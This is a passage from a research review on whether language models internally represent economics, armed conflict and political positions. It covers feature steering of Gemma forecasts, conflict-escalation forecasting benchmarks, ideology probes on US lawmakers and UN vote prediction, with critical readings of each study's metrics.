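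The individual topics within each theme fit economic theory less well. In textbooks, the cost of borrowing has a large effect on firms' investment, yet cost of capital is not among the four largest corporate topics, and it and eight others together make up only 13 per cent of that theme. In the consumption forecast, unemployment, inflation, monetary policy, the yield curve and tariffs together make up only 12 per cent of the macroeconomic theme, half the share of quantitative easing (bond purchases by central banks). Some of the influence of borrowing costs may appear under other themes or labels. A more basic limit is that the shares are calculated from absolute values, which discard direction, so the chart would look the same if the model treated higher borrowing costs as good for investment.

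Word association could also produce this pattern. The later layers may give extra weight to words in the article that resemble words in the question, and a model could do that without understanding how bond rates are set. The word "bond" in the question can't have activated the bond concepts on the article's words, because Gemma processes text from left to right and the prompt gives the article first. The features active on those words are therefore the same for all fourteen questions, and only the sensitivities differ.

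The researchers also asked Gemma to pick the topics that mattered for each forecast and give them weights adding up to 100. For four of the fourteen quantities, including both interest rates, its weights did not correlate significantly with the measured contributions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's explanations are an unreliable guide to its reasoning. That seems right, although a mismatch could also mean the scan mislabels some features.

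### The Treasury bill error

Most of the disagreement on Treasury bills came from the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted rising rates and forecasters expected them to fall. The researchers gave Gemma one sentence about a crisis caused by a housing bubble and asked for an explanation. It answered that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills, which would push up their rates. Frightened investors do buy Treasury bills, but heavy buying raises the price of a bill, which lowers its rate.

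In another experiment, the same model correctly chose the statement that bond prices fall when interest rates increase. The relationship was available to the model, but it did not apply it. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can contain all the relevant concepts without connecting them the way the economy does.

The team then amplified the feature most closely tied to quantitative easing, using the same strength for every article. The false spike in 2008 disappeared, and the forecasts closely tracked the professionals' revisions. When the team asked the model about the housing crisis again, its answer was that central banks typically lower rates to stimulate the economy.

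This shows that the feature affects the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model represents how monetary policy works. The researchers knew that rates had fallen and chose a feature likely to lower the model's forecasts. A model that only associates central bank support with lower rates would also lower its forecasts when that feature was strengthened, even if it didn't represent how a crisis leads to a policy response and then to a new rate. A stronger test would strengthen a feature for, say, a rate rise and check whether forecasts of investment, house building and inflation all moved in the right directions and by plausible amounts.

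### Steering towards caution and optimism

Chen and colleagues also used steering to change the model's attitude to risk. They had it choose between American government bonds and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. As they gradually strengthened a feature associated with risk aversion, the probability of the model choosing the bonds rose smoothly. When they instead told the model in the prompt to be 10 or 20 per cent more risk-averse, the probability jumped. Such instructions produced similar jumps in GPT-5.5, a much larger and newer model.

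In a more revealing test, the model chose between two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, and the model chose the better project at every steering strength. When it was instead instructed to be risk-averse, in increasingly strong terms, it eventually switched to the worse project. The instructions also reduced the activity of features for capital budgeting and increased the activity of features for hedging. The model can therefore separate caution from value in a simple case, which is modest evidence of structure.

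The researchers argue that prompts change many concepts at once while steering isolates one. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because adding a single feature's vector is designed to leave the other features at that layer mostly unchanged, though later layers may respond more broadly. The chosen feature also may not be specific to financial risk, since Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature labels, describes it as "avoidance and caution in various contexts".

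To study optimism, the team had Gemma classify 2.1 million short Reuters alerts about American companies as good or bad for the share price. It classified 67.6 per cent as good, although only 48.7 per cent of the matching returns were positive. Lowering a feature for positive sentiment reduced the share classified as good to 58.4 per cent, and raising the feature by the same amount increased it to 77.4 per cent. When the prompt told the model to be less optimistic, it classified almost all the alerts as bad.

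With the feature lowered, the average daily return rose from 0.95 to 1.05 per cent after a "good" verdict and from -0.94 to -0.67 per cent after a "bad" one. Both averages could rise because borderline companies moved from "good" to "bad", even if the model understood no alert better. Chen and colleagues also describe the effect as a shift in the threshold for a positive verdict. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a trading strategy built on the verdicts rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.51.

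### When a label does not describe the effect

All these results depend on labeling each feature by the texts that activate it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that such a label can misdescribe what a feature does even when it correctly describes when the feature is active. They studied small chat models' answers to questions such as what fascinates them. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model related to the one in the financial study, one feature was most active when the model's answers identified it as an AI and compared it with humans.

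The label describes only part of the feature's effect. Lowering the feature reduced the share of answers with these disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, as the label would suggest. But the model also wrote as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text remained about as varied as normal, so this change was not a side effect of the model breaking down.

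Raising a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B should have produced more disclaimers in answers to questions about the model's identity. Instead, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5 per cent to 34.4 per cent, and many disclaimers were replaced by text about contemplation and the nature of thought. This evidence is weaker, because only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features most closely tied to this style of answer in Qwen and found no further clear case. Their work shows that a label can mislead in this way, but not how often it does.

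They recommend testing a feature at many strengths. The financial study's optimism feature holds up well by that standard, since the share of positive verdicts rose steadily across seven strengths. The evidence that steering corrects the Treasury bill forecasts comes from only one strength. The steered model's explanation also cited ordinary rate cuts and did not mention bond purchases, so "quantitative easing" may be too narrow a name for the feature used there.

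Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked three Qwen features that all seemed to concern philosophical or introspective talk. Lowering any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Lowering all three together sometimes kept the recipe's layout but replaced its contents with meaningless codes. A strict check found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the hidden states equally strongly in random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. Economic features might likewise have joint effects that steering them one at a time would not reveal.

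### Steering simulated people

Economists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) provides another test of what steering changes, using 40 simulated people run on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than Gemma. In a lottery, each could take 50 tokens for certain or a coin toss that paid either a prize, which varied in size, or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average when the prize is 100, so anyone who demands more than 100 to choose the toss is averse to risk.

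| Method | Prize at which the simulated people switch to the gamble |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 |
| Prompt describing a risk-taking person | About 20 |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 140 |
| Prompt with worked examples and reasoning | 97 to 101, however many examples chose the gamble |
| Raising two risk-related autoencoder features | About 50 to 75, depending on strength |
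| Adding a linear probe's vector | Any chosen point from about 30 to 200, with an average miss of 2 |

Small changes in wording had large effects here as well. Telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, but "slightly" made it gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens. The autoencoder features gave finer control than prompt wording, and the probe gave finer control than either.

The most active features predicted the model's choice poorly. In the lottery, they related to the task of comparing probabilities and selecting between options. They stayed much the same when the prompt described a risk-taker, even though the model's behaviour changed completely. Other highly ranked features had little obvious relevance, such as one for explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request.

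Fan and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish hidden states that led to the gamble from those that led to the safe option, while varying the prize. Since the prize largely decided the model's choice, the probe may have learned to detect a large prize instead of a taste for risk. Adding its vector would make the model gamble sooner in either case, so that effect doesn't show which one the probe detects.

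Steering was less useful for creativity. The researchers asked for unusual uses of a brick and improvements to a stapler, and five language models from different companies scored the ideas. Raising creativity features lowered the average brick score by 0.23 points and raised the average stapler score by 0.45. Asking the model to reason first raised the brick score by 1.52. A probe could move the brick scores from about 4.0 to 8.2, according to one judge, but always fell short of high targets.

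The last experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. The simulated people played the second player and normally accepted offers above about 30. When the prompt described an altruist, they accepted 10, and a probe could set the threshold anywhere between 30 and 60. Fan and colleagues interpret greater acceptance as altruism. But a selfish player would also accept 10 tokens, because the alternative is nothing, and people who reject low offers often do so to punish unfairness. Based on acceptance rates alone, the vector they call altruism could equally stand for self-interest or a general readiness to agree.

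## Forecasting and analysing armed conflict

Nearly all the evidence on whether language models understand war comes from their answers. Researchers have fitted probes for city coordinates, years of death and late mortgage payments, but nobody seems to have published a probe for how intense a conflict is, how many people it kills or how it ends. Results from static word vectors give little reason to expect such a probe to succeed easily. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, predictions of countries' casualties from these vectors were less accurate than always predicting the average.

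The closest study of model internals concerns violence in general. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) used public sparse autoencoders to study how five fairly small models represent religions. They entered sentences such as "This is the Quran", recorded the 20 most active features for each sentence, and counted how many also responded to prompts about terrorists and extremists. Islam had the largest overlap in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, it shared 45 features with the violence prompts, while the other four religions shared 36 or 37 each. The similar counts suggest that most of the shared features have little to do with any particular religion. The extra overlap for Islam looks like a stereotype from the training text, which a model could have without representing anything about how wars unfold.

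### The same forecast every month

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama-2 could forecast violence one month ahead in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran. For about 59 months per country between 2020 and 2024, each model chose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths. The true figures came from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which compiles records of violent events from news and other reports.

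In one version of the test, the models had to rely on parametric knowledge, meaning what they can state from their trained weights. In the other, they also received a summary of news from the previous three months, two scores for how hostile that news was, and weekly death counts for the previous 12 weeks.

GPT-4's labels were most accurate for Sudan, where it was right in 74.6 per cent of months without any news. Another of its scores shows how little this means. Macro precision takes each label in turn, works out how often the model was right when it used that label, and averages the results over the four labels. A label that the model never uses counts as zero. Suppose a forecaster answers "stable conflict" in all 59 months, and that label is correct in 44 of them:

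$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{44}{59} = 0.746 \qquad\qquad \text{macro precision} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{44}{59} + 0 + 0 + 0\right) = 0.186$$

Both numbers match GPT-4's published scores for Sudan, and its other three scores for these labels also match. GPT-4 therefore almost certainly gave the same label every month, even though a new war broke out in Sudan during that period. Its accuracy is just the label's base rate, the share of months in which that label was correct.

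Nemkova and colleagues also used fixed thresholds to convert GPT-4's death estimates into labels. This raised its accuracy without news to 73 per cent for Ethiopia and 83 per cent for Somalia, and they take the Somalia figure as a sign that the model had learned useful general patterns. But in each of the five countries, giving every month the same label would produce the same scores.

When GPT-4 assigned the label itself, it was correct in only 27 per cent of months in Ethiopia and 17 per cent in Somalia. Its labels and its death estimates must therefore often have contradicted each other. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 based both on a single internal picture of each war, unless it used different definitions of the labels from the researchers.

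The effect of adding news is difficult to judge because the published tables seem to contain copying errors. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical to four decimals with and without news, and its scores for Israel with news are the same as Llama-2's without news. In the other three countries, news made GPT-4's labels slightly less accurate for Sudan and Somalia and much less accurate for Iran, where accuracy fell from 47 to 34 per cent. For Sudan, however, GPT-4 began to use other labels and caught some of the rarer changes. Its estimates of monthly deaths in Sudan were off by an average of 513 without news and 518 with it, even though the prompt with news included recent death counts. For Iran, the average error fell from 176 to 97.

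Memory could have helped with some of these months, as it did with GPT-4o's answers about past American growth. It probably helped less here, because very few articles report Somalia's death toll for a given month, while thousands report the American growth rate.

### Escalation in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) examined whether press coverage affects what models know about wars. The study covers 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 and groups them by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranges from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. A war with enormous coverage can still have a middling ratio if it has many events. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but its ratio was 4.2 because ACLED recorded more than 266,000 events there.

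Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were given only a country's name and a 30-day period and asked to predict whether deaths from armed conflict would rise above 130 per cent of their recent level. The test set covers the last 30 months for each country, 660 cases in all, and violence escalated in 132 of them.

Seven countries had no more than two articles per event: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 of their cases. Violence did escalate in 53, so its precision, the share of its warnings that came true, was 53/210, or 0.252. Its recall, the share of escalations that it predicted, was 1. The study's main score, F1, combines the two:

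$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.252 \times 1}{0.252 + 1} = 0.403$$

GPT-4o scored only 0.323 on the same cases, although it did vary its answers. A coin-tosser can exploit F1 in the same way as Llama. If violence escalates in a share *b* of cases and someone predicts escalation at random in a share *q* of them, precision will be about *b* and recall about *q*, which gives

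$$F_1 \approx \frac{2bq}{b+q}$$

The expected score from random guessing rises with *q*, the share of cases answered yes, so a forecaster who knows nothing scores best by always saying yes. GPT-4o said yes in 145 of the 210 cases. Random guesses at that rate would score about 0.37, slightly better than GPT-4o did.

The next table covers all 660 cases. The number of warnings and the share that came true were calculated from the published results for each country or group. The simple rule predicts escalation if deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. The statistical formula is a logistic regression, which weighs eleven figures about the past 30 days but does not take the country's identity as an input.

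| Forecaster | Information | Warnings | Came true | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | None | 660 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and period | 456 | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Country and period | 273 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 201 | 21% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 154 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Simple rule | Deaths in the past four weeks | 149 | 29% | 0.31 |
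| Statistical formula | Eleven figures on the past 30 days | 256 | 30% | 0.40 |

Even the best method raises far more false alarms than correct warnings, so escalation is hard for anyone to predict. When the language models were given only country names, their warnings were correct slightly more often than the base rate of 20 per cent, because the models had learned which countries are violent. For example, both models answered no every month for Belarus, Mexico and Poland, where violence never escalated.

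The models showed almost no ability to predict when violence would escalate. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. In the eight countries where GPT-4o varied its answers, 23 per cent of its warnings came true, about the same as the share of months in which violence escalated (24 per cent). Nemkova concludes that the models "do not forecast conflict" and only sort countries into categories.

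The test is harsher than it looks, though, because the 660 cases start in about September 2023 and GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023. A human expert who had read no news since then would also have no reason to answer differently for March and April 2025. Such an expert could still be faulted for predicting escalation in Myanmar every month, since it happened in only 3 of the 30 months. The statistical formula had the latest death counts, so its higher score does not show that the language models overlooked something they knew.

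Nemkova also reports that the models' fixed answers persist across all 74 months of the full dataset, including years covered by their training text. This is better evidence that the models had not retained how each war developed, because they could have used memorised information for those years.

### What supplied figures and reports change

Nemkova then added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. F1 fell for both models overall, which Nemkova treats as proof that evidence makes them worse. Part of the fall comes from how F1 is calculated. In the seven least-covered countries, Llama cut its warnings from 210 to 70, and the share that came true rose from 25 to 30 per cent. Its F1 still dropped from 0.403 to 0.342, because it no longer caught every escalation by warning every time. Random warnings at the new rate would have scored about 0.29, so the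 counts had made its answers there slightly more informative.

In the middle group of countries, both models' warnings came true less often than random ones would have. Across all 660 cases, only 16 per cent of GPT-4o's warnings came true, compared with about 20 per cent expected from random warnings. GPT-4o may have misread the trend, but a gap of that size could also be chance. The comparison with the statistical formula is again uneven, because the formula had death counts up to the start of the forecast period, whereas the language models' figures stopped a month earlier and counted events instead of deaths. Nemkova acknowledges that models might do better with richer evidence.

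Smaller models often misread reports of conflict, which limits how much news can help them forecast it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well models could use short ACLED descriptions to sort 1,000 events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon into six types, such as battles, riots and violence against civilians. Four general-purpose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters got 65 to 79 per cent right for Nigeria and 62 to 70 per cent for Cameroon. Adding phrases that cast one side as illegitimate changed up to 34 per cent of a model's labels for Nigeria and up to 67 per cent for Cameroon.

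Muki and Owolabi trained two models further on 81,104 African conflict events. These models were right at least 94 per cent of the time and hardly reacted to such phrases. General-purpose models of this size therefore seem to respond partly to the tone of a report. This is a serious weakness when the subject is war, because the armies and governments that supply much of the news choose their words to make the other side look illegitimate.

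### A war that began after the models' training

A major war began in the Middle East in February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models then in use. This gave researchers an unusual opportunity to test forecasts of events the models had not seen in training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5 on the war's first days. They chose eleven points in time between 27 February, just before American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and 6 March. At each point, they gave the models up to about 120,000 tokens of news articles from twelve outlets, all published before that moment. The models then answered questions about what would happen next, giving an analysis and a probability. There were 42 questions with checkable outcomes, and each model answered each question once.

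In some answers, the models traced causes through several steps. After attacks on oil tankers, Claude argued that insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz without a physical blockade by refusing to cover ships. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas, GPT-5.4 expected Europe and Asia to bid against each other for the remaining supply and poorer countries in South and Southeast Asia to run short first. The models were less consistent about politics. Before the strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks between the United States and Iran, while Claude thought the American military build-up was already too large for Washington to back down without losing credibility.

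Li and colleagues conclude that the models often show strong strategic reasoning, and that they are more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among many actors. The judgement about reasoning rests on the researchers' own reading of the answers, without a comparison group of human analysts. For the checkable questions, two researchers extracted a probability *p* from each answer. They set *y* to 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing, at least a week later, and to 0 if it had not. The score is

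$$\text{score} = 1 - |p - y|$$

A forecast of 80 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.8. The average score across all models and questions was 0.72. Economic questions averaged 0.79 and questions about the outbreak of the war averaged 0.74. Political questions and questions about the war spreading to other countries each averaged 0.67.

This score rewards overstated confidence. If an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.58 on average, while one who says the event is certain will score 0.70. GPT-5.4 may therefore have come last, with 0.63, more because of cautious forecasts than poor judgement. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers.

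The evidence that the models did better on economic questions than on political ones is also weak. Several of the economic questions were easy, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production and whether importing countries would look for other suppliers. The political group has only seven questions, and its average rises to 0.73 without the one on whether bodies such as the European Union or the United Nations would push for negotiations. The models scored lowest on a question about Iran's nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Most models expected Iran to withdraw, but it had not done so by the time of writing.

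The study lacks the kind of base-rate comparison that helped with Sudan, so it isn't clear how much better the models did than someone who expected the war to get worse at every step. That person would have done well in these eight days, but Li and colleagues chose this crisis because it had turned into a major war, and the same expectation would fail in a crisis that passed quietly. The 42 outcomes also amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests, because one decision in Washington or Tehran could settle several of them. A single war can show that a model can produce a sensible analysis of events it has never read about, but it can't show how often the model would be right about wars in general.

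The restriction to earlier news did not fully work either. The study's timeline dates Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader to 3 March, but Claude treats it as a fact in a sample answer to a question set on 28 February. The same answer mentions Iranian strikes on American bases in five countries, then gives a 95 per cent probability that Iran will retaliate. Claude could not have learned this in training, so it presumably came from the supplied articles, perhaps ones that news sites had updated after publication.

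Those articles also contained expert commentary. Li and colleagues credit the models with recognising that Iran would respond more forcefully than it had to American strikes in June 2025. In the sample answer, Claude argues that surviving that earlier war had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of a total one, but it attributes this argument to an analysis on the website Responsible Statecraft. Choosing a good argument from more than a hundred articles takes some skill, but a different skill from working out how a government under attack will behave.

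### Why neglected wars are the better test

In the monthly forecasts, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B roughly identified which countries are violent but could not predict when a war would escalate. These results don't show that the models have learned how wars unfold. However, both models date from 2024, and newer ones with good current news might do much better.

Nemkova's results do not establish that thin press coverage makes models fall back on a fixed answer, though this is plausible. Llama also predicted escalation every month in Ukraine and Israel, two of the most heavily reported conflicts. The group with the most articles per event contains only five escalations, four of them in Iran, so GPT-4o's failure to predict any of them is weak evidence about the effect of coverage. Nemkova had no access to the models' training data and does not claim to have shown a cause. ACLED's records may also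 be thinner where fewer journalists work, which would make the answers used to score the models less reliable there.

Some wars are written about far more than others, which affects what a good answer shows about a model's understanding. Heavy reporting affects even simple word vectors, in which the years form a smooth line that bends at the two world wars. When asked about a famous war, a model can repeat analysis from thousands of commentators, and its judgement may depend on which commentators were in its training data. Models' views of the war in Ukraine, for instance, vary with the language of the question. Much less commentary is available on Myanmar or the Central African Republic. If a model could use a few weeks of plain event reports from either country to predict when the fighting would intensify, and beat a simple rule based on recent deaths, that would be much stronger evidence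 of a general understanding of war than a fluent analysis of the Strait of Hormuz.

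## Political positions of legislators and states

Unlike the research on wars, some of the research on political positions examines models' internal activations. The best of it concerns the US Congress, because political scientists already have a reliable score for each member's political position. Kim, Evans and Schein (*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) used linear probes to recover these scores from models' activations, then used the probes to change what the models wrote.

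### A score computed from votes

The number, called DW-NOMINATE, places lawmakers on a scale from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on how they vote. The method assumes that each lawmaker has a fixed position and tends to vote for the bill or the status quo, whichever is closer to that position. A program finds the positions that make the recorded votes most likely, without any information about parties or the content of the bills. Two senators who nearly always vote alike end up close together. The full method uses more than one dimension. Kim and colleagues used the first, which political scientists usually interpret as running from liberal to conservative.

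The researchers took the scores of all 552 people associated with the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president. For each one, they asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and supplied the opening words, "In 2019, [name] said that". After those words, they recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 probes, one for each head. They trained each probe on half of the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half.

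The first three columns of figures are rank correlations. The last column shows how closely the slant of a model's writing followed the strength of steering.

| Model | Lawmakers, best head | Lawmakers, 32 best heads averaged | News outlets | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

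Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, even the best heads reached a correlation of only about 0.15, so the high correlations don't come from picking the best of a thousand chance results.

### Party or ideology?

Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap on this scale, so a probe could do well just by detecting a lawmaker's party. If the parties do not overlap at all and a share *p* of the members belongs to one of them, someone who knows only party labels can expect a rank correlation of

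$$\rho_{\text{same score for all}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{random order within parties}} = 3p(1-p)$$

The formula on the left applies if everyone in a party gets the same score. With two parties of equal size, it gives 0.87, which is what the averaged probes achieved on Llama-2. But a probe almost never gives two people the same score. If it placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican and ordered the members of each party at random, it would get only 0.75. To reach 0.87 while still separating the parties perfectly, it would need a rank correlation of about 0.5 within each party. So the probes appear to recover mostly party, plus a moderate amount about how liberal or conservative members are relative to others in their party.

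Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party, which would settle this. They also split the lawmakers at random rather than by party, so their results don't show whether a probe trained only on Democrats could rank Republicans by political position.

To test whether the models had simply memorised published DW-NOMINATE scores, the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. The prompt now began a news report by a named outlet, and the researchers compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles together. News outlets have no voting records, and therefore no DW-NOMINATE scores, yet the rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80. The probes must therefore detect something more general than memorised scores. They could still be detecting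 word associations, since people write about Fox News and Republican senators in similar terms. The study does not include a control with static word vectors, which would show how much of the result such associations explain.

### Steering what a model writes

The researchers then added the probes' weights to the attention heads' activations while the models wrote statements on nine issues, including abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of all 1,134 statements on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings were very close to the average ratings given by ten people from across the political spectrum. This steering shifted the slant in the intended direction in all three models, most reliably on immigration and abortion. At much higher steering strengths, most of the text became incoherent.

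In Llama-2, steering worked only in the first 21 layers, where the strength of the steering had a correlation of 0.54 with the slant of the text. In the last 11 layers the correlation was about zero, although some heads there predict ideology nearly as well as any in the model. Probes on those heads are clearly reading information that no longer affects the output at that point in the network.

Steering also worked on two events from after Llama-2's knowledge cutoff, an American law promoting nuclear power and the 2023 strike by car workers. The prompt supplied the facts, and with 21 texts on each event, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.47. In the published examples, the model supports the nuclear law whichever way it is steered. It stresses climate change and communities harmed by pollution when steered left, and argues that the country should not depend on Russia and China for energy when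 steered right. The unsteered text already mentioned climate change and Russian fuel, so steering may have changed the emphasis rather than supplied new arguments. Even so, a direction that only swapped approval for disapproval would not have changed the model's reasons while leaving its support in place.

### Why the same direction barely moves votes

If this direction represents political ideology in general, steering along it should also affect a model's outputs on other political tasks. Zhang (2025) tested this in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B and two newer models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

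In one task, the models judged whether 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it call most of them conservative, and steering it to the right made it call most of them liberal, as if it were judging them from its own new position. Qwen usually did the same and Llama-3.1 usually did the opposite, but in both Qwen and Llama-3.1 the direction of the effect depended on how many attention heads Zhang steered. Many of the published correlations are above 0.9 in absolute value, but they compare averages at only seven steering strengths. They measure how regular the shift was, so they can be high even when the shift is small.

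In another task, the prompt described a liberal or conservative voter and asked whether that person would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal voter almost always chose Biden, however strongly Zhang steered the model. For the conservative voter, steering shifted Llama-3.1's answers in the expected direction and hardly changed Qwen's. Steering Llama-2 to the right had the opposite of the expected effect, producing more answers for Biden. Zhang concludes that models represent political ideology in several partly separate ways. Zhang also considers that the answers may be hard to shift because developers train chat models to give neutral or socially acceptable answers about elections.

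The liberal voter's resistance to steering may be a good sign, because the prompt says that the voter is liberal and how a liberal would vote is a factual question. A model that separates a writer's own stance from its knowledge of how other people vote should give the same answer whatever stance it is steered towards. Steering Gemma towards caution likewise did not change its choice between two equally risky projects. This explanation does not fit the conservative voter in Llama-2. If steering to the right produces votes for Biden, the steering direction probably represents something besides ideology.

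### From American parties to foreign ones

Kim and colleagues also applied their American probes for Llama-2 to 411 parties in other countries, using left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, an international dataset on party positions. The rank correlation fell to 0.53. It was 0.92 for New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but much lower for other countries and negative for some. Most countries have few parties, so a single country's result could be due to chance. With five parties, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.9 or higher about one time in 24. Still, the four countries that the researchers highlight for high correlations are all mainly English-speaking, which suggests that the probes work best where politics resembles American politics or where English texts describe it in American terms.

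Alliances often survive a change from a left-wing to a right-wing government, so a model could place every party correctly from left to right without representing which countries support each other. Political scientists estimate states' positions separately, from votes in the UN General Assembly, using much the same logic as DW-NOMINATE. Researchers could therefore probe for states' positions in the same way as for legislators'. They would prompt a model for a statement by a country's delegate, fit the probe to the estimated positions, and test it on whole regions left out of the fitting, so that it could not succeed just because neighbours vote alike.

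The UN studies described next use only models' answers. They examine whether a model can predict how a country will vote and how the model itself votes when asked. These questions are easy to confuse, but a model might correctly predict that the United States will oppose a resolution on the right to food and still vote for it itself.

### Predicting votes in the Security Council

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict votes in the UN Security Council, using records from 1994 to 2024. They gave a model the text of a draft resolution and asked it to vote in favour, vote against or abstain as the representative of one of the council's 15 members.

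The dataset has 17,430 votes, of which 17,020 were in favour, 391 were abstentions and only 16 were against. Someone who always answered "in favour" would be right 98 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{correct in favour}}{\text{all in favour}} + \frac{\text{correct against}}{\text{all against}} + \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}\right)$$

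A model that always answered "in favour" would score one third on this measure. GPT-4o scored 0.82, DeepSeek-V3 0.72 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.70. GPT-4o must therefore have recognised many of the rare cases in which a country did not vote in favour. It could do this only by connecting a draft's content with a particular state's interests or past behaviour. This is the best evidence among the results on states that a model has learned something about their positions.

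However, the balanced accuracy depends heavily on a few votes. The 1,162 drafts in this task drew only 16 votes against, and about half of those were in the test set, so one more correct answer among them would raise the score by about 0.04. Very few of the drafts can have been vetoed, because a permanent member vetoes a draft by voting against it. The task therefore mostly tests whether a model can predict who will abstain on a resolution that passes.

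A separate task, predicting whether a draft would be adopted, covers more of the serious disputes. Of the 1,978 drafts, 98 were not adopted. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for always predicting adoption. This is a modest result, given that the model had the full text and its training data probably included news reports about many of the outcomes. Most of the votes also took place before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so the drafts' wording could have helped the model recall them.

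Liang and colleagues also asked models to pick from a list the country that co-sponsored a draft resolution with another. GPT-4o chose correctly 73 per cent of the time from two countries and 46 per cent of the time from five, compared with 50 and 20 per cent by chance. This comes close to testing whether the model knows which countries work together, but countries that sponsor resolutions together also appear together in the news, so word associations might explain much of the result. The study's older text classifier, BERT, is not a useful baseline because it evidently failed to perform the task. It was right about 1 per cent of the time when choosing between two countries, far below chance. A better baseline for the voting task would be a rule that repeats each country's last vote on the same subject.

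### How the models themselves vote

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how models themselves would vote on UN General Assembly resolutions. He gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model the texts of 5,555 resolutions that were adopted, but not unanimously, from 1946 to 2025. He told each model to judge only the content, not to assume that it represented any country, and to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

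He compared the models with states in two ways. For the simpler one, he coded opposition as -1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. The agreement between model *m* and country *c* over their *N* common votes is then

$$S_{mc} = 1 - \frac{\sum_v (y_{mv} - y_{cv})^2}{4N}$$

Identical records score 1 and opposite records score 0. This measure's weakness is that two voters who approve of nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they have nothing else in common.

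The other method estimates each voter's position, as DW-NOMINATE does. It assumes that voter *i*'s attitude to resolution *v* in session *t* is

$$Z_{itv} = \beta_v\,\theta_{it} + \varepsilon_{itv}$$

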